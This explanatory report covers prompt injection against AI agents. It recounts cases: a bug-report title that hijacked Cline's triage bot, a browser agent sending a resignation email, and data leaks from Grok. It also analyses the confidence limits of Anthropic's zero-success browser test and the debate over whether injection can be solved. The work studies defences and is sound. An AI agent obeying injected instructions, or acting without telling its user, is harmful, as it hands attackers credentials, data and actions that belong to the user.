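Three successes out of three are too few to show that such attacks always work. Even if the three goals had been independent trials, the result would be consistent with a true success rate as low as 37%. They probably weren't independent, because all three attacks were on the same agent. The test is better evidence that an attack developed in a simulation can work on the real system.

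### Incidents and demonstrations

The clearest case of actual harm involved Cline, an AI coding tool. On February 17, 2026, someone used a stolen publishing credential to release an altered version of Cline's command-line program. For about eight hours, anyone who installed that version also got OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, without agreeing to it.

LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays an account that counts about 4,000 downloads and attributes the theft to prompt injection. The attacker put an instruction in a bug report's title, and an AI bot that sorted bug reports followed it. A researcher quoted in the AI Incident Database had confirmed the weakness on a copy of Cline's project but denies testing it on the real one.

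Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) says that the release contained no malicious code and that OpenClaw is a legitimate open-source project. The harm was therefore limited to unwanted software, but an attacker with the same credential could have released something far worse. A single hijacked bot affected thousands of people because it gave the attacker a way to reach the credential, and a success rate for the bot's model would not have measured that access.

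Most of the other well-documented cases are demonstrations, including the resignation email that OpenAI's browser agent sent in December 2025. OpenAI trained the agent against that kind of attack and released the new version to all users. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams successfully attacked AI agents within ten days in July 2026. Their targets included Claude for Chrome and agents' memory. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports that a researcher got the chatbot Grok to leak personal data, and that the flaw remained unfixed about two months after Grok's maker learned of it.

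A demonstration proves that a weakness exists, but not how often criminals exploit it. A list of incidents can't provide a success rate either, because nobody knows how many attacks failed. The public record probably also misses some successful attacks, since an agent can carry one out without mentioning it to the user.

### What zero successes can prove

No attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 with auto mode on in any of the 129 scenarios of Anthropic's July 2026 browser test. This is good news, but a small share of vulnerable scenarios could have escaped the test by luck. If the true share is $p$, and the scenarios are independent random draws, the chance of finding no vulnerable ones is

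$$(1-p)^{129}.$$

This chance falls to 5% when

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/129} \approx 2.3\%.$$

At 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as about 2.3%. Dividing three by the number of scenarios gives nearly the same answer. By that rule, showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 scenarios with no successes.

Anthropic made ten attempts in each scenario, for a total of 1,290, but attempts in the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. The upper limit on the success rate per attempt is therefore higher than the limit of about 0.23% that 1,290 independent attempts would give. Anthropic also found no successes against Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5, but it used the same 129 scenarios, so those results don't add new scenarios to the sample.

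With auto mode on, attackers broke no scenarios with Opus 5 and one with Opus 4.8, which gives an upper limit of about 3.6% for Opus 4.8. This difference is too small to show by itself that Opus 5 is safer than Opus 4.8 when both have auto mode. The evidence that auto mode helps is much stronger, since attackers broke 11 of the same scenarios when Opus 5 ran without safeguards.

The 2.3% limit applies only if future scenarios and attacks resemble those in the test. It doesn't cover a new kind of attack or an attacker who has practiced against auto mode. In July, Anthropic was still setting up a bug bounty for Opus 5, which would let people attack the new model directly.

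An ordinary browsing task carries less risk than the limit, because it usually contains no attack. Suppose one real task in 10,000 contains an attack like those in the test. A 2.3% success rate would then mean one hijack in about 435,000 tasks. That is a small risk for one user, but a product that handles 100 million tasks a day would have about 230 hijacks in that time.

### Can anyone solve prompt injection?

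The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported the browser result of zero and explained that it holds only with auto mode on. The security expert Bruce Schneier was more cautious. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), he wrote that prevention is impossible in the general case, but that developers are getting much better at blocking injection in specific cases.

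The companies that build agents have also avoided promising a complete solution. In December 2025, OpenAI called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to online scams, which keep changing as people learn to recognize them. Google's security team similarly wrote in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) that a company can't solve this problem once and move on.

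A reader of Schneier's blog objected to his claim that prompt injection can't be prevented. The reader argued that the paper Schneier relied on is about jailbreaks and doesn't prove anything so general about injection. The reader accepted that current models, which read trusted and untrusted text in one stream, may always confuse the two to some extent. But a different kind of model might keep them separate.

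Another commenter defended the claim by comparing prompt injection to secret communication. Two parties who share some information can hide a message from an observer who lacks it. Similarly, an attacker could write an instruction that the model can interpret but a filter can't. This is a good reason to doubt that any filter can recognize every malicious text, but a weaker argument against limits on what an agent can do. If an agent has no way to send money, an attacker can't make it pay, however well the instruction is hidden.

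Proof that no defense can stop every attack also wouldn't show how often attacks succeed. The rate might be 10% or one in a billion. Anthropic's zero is compatible with Schneier's claim because the zero comes from a limited set of attacks on one system, while the claim is about all possible attacks. They would conflict only if someone used the zero to argue that no working attack exists.

The main disagreement is over how much a small remaining success rate matters. Willison argued in early 2025 that a security filter that catches 99% of attacks is effectively worthless, because attackers will look for the 1% that still work and need only one success to steal private data. This argument is most convincing when an attacker can practice in private and then reuse what works, as GPT-Red did with the vending machine. It is less convincing for the crude injections that Google found on the web.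 The people who write these often don't seem to test them against a particular agent, so a filter that stops 99% of them would prevent almost all the hijacks they cause.
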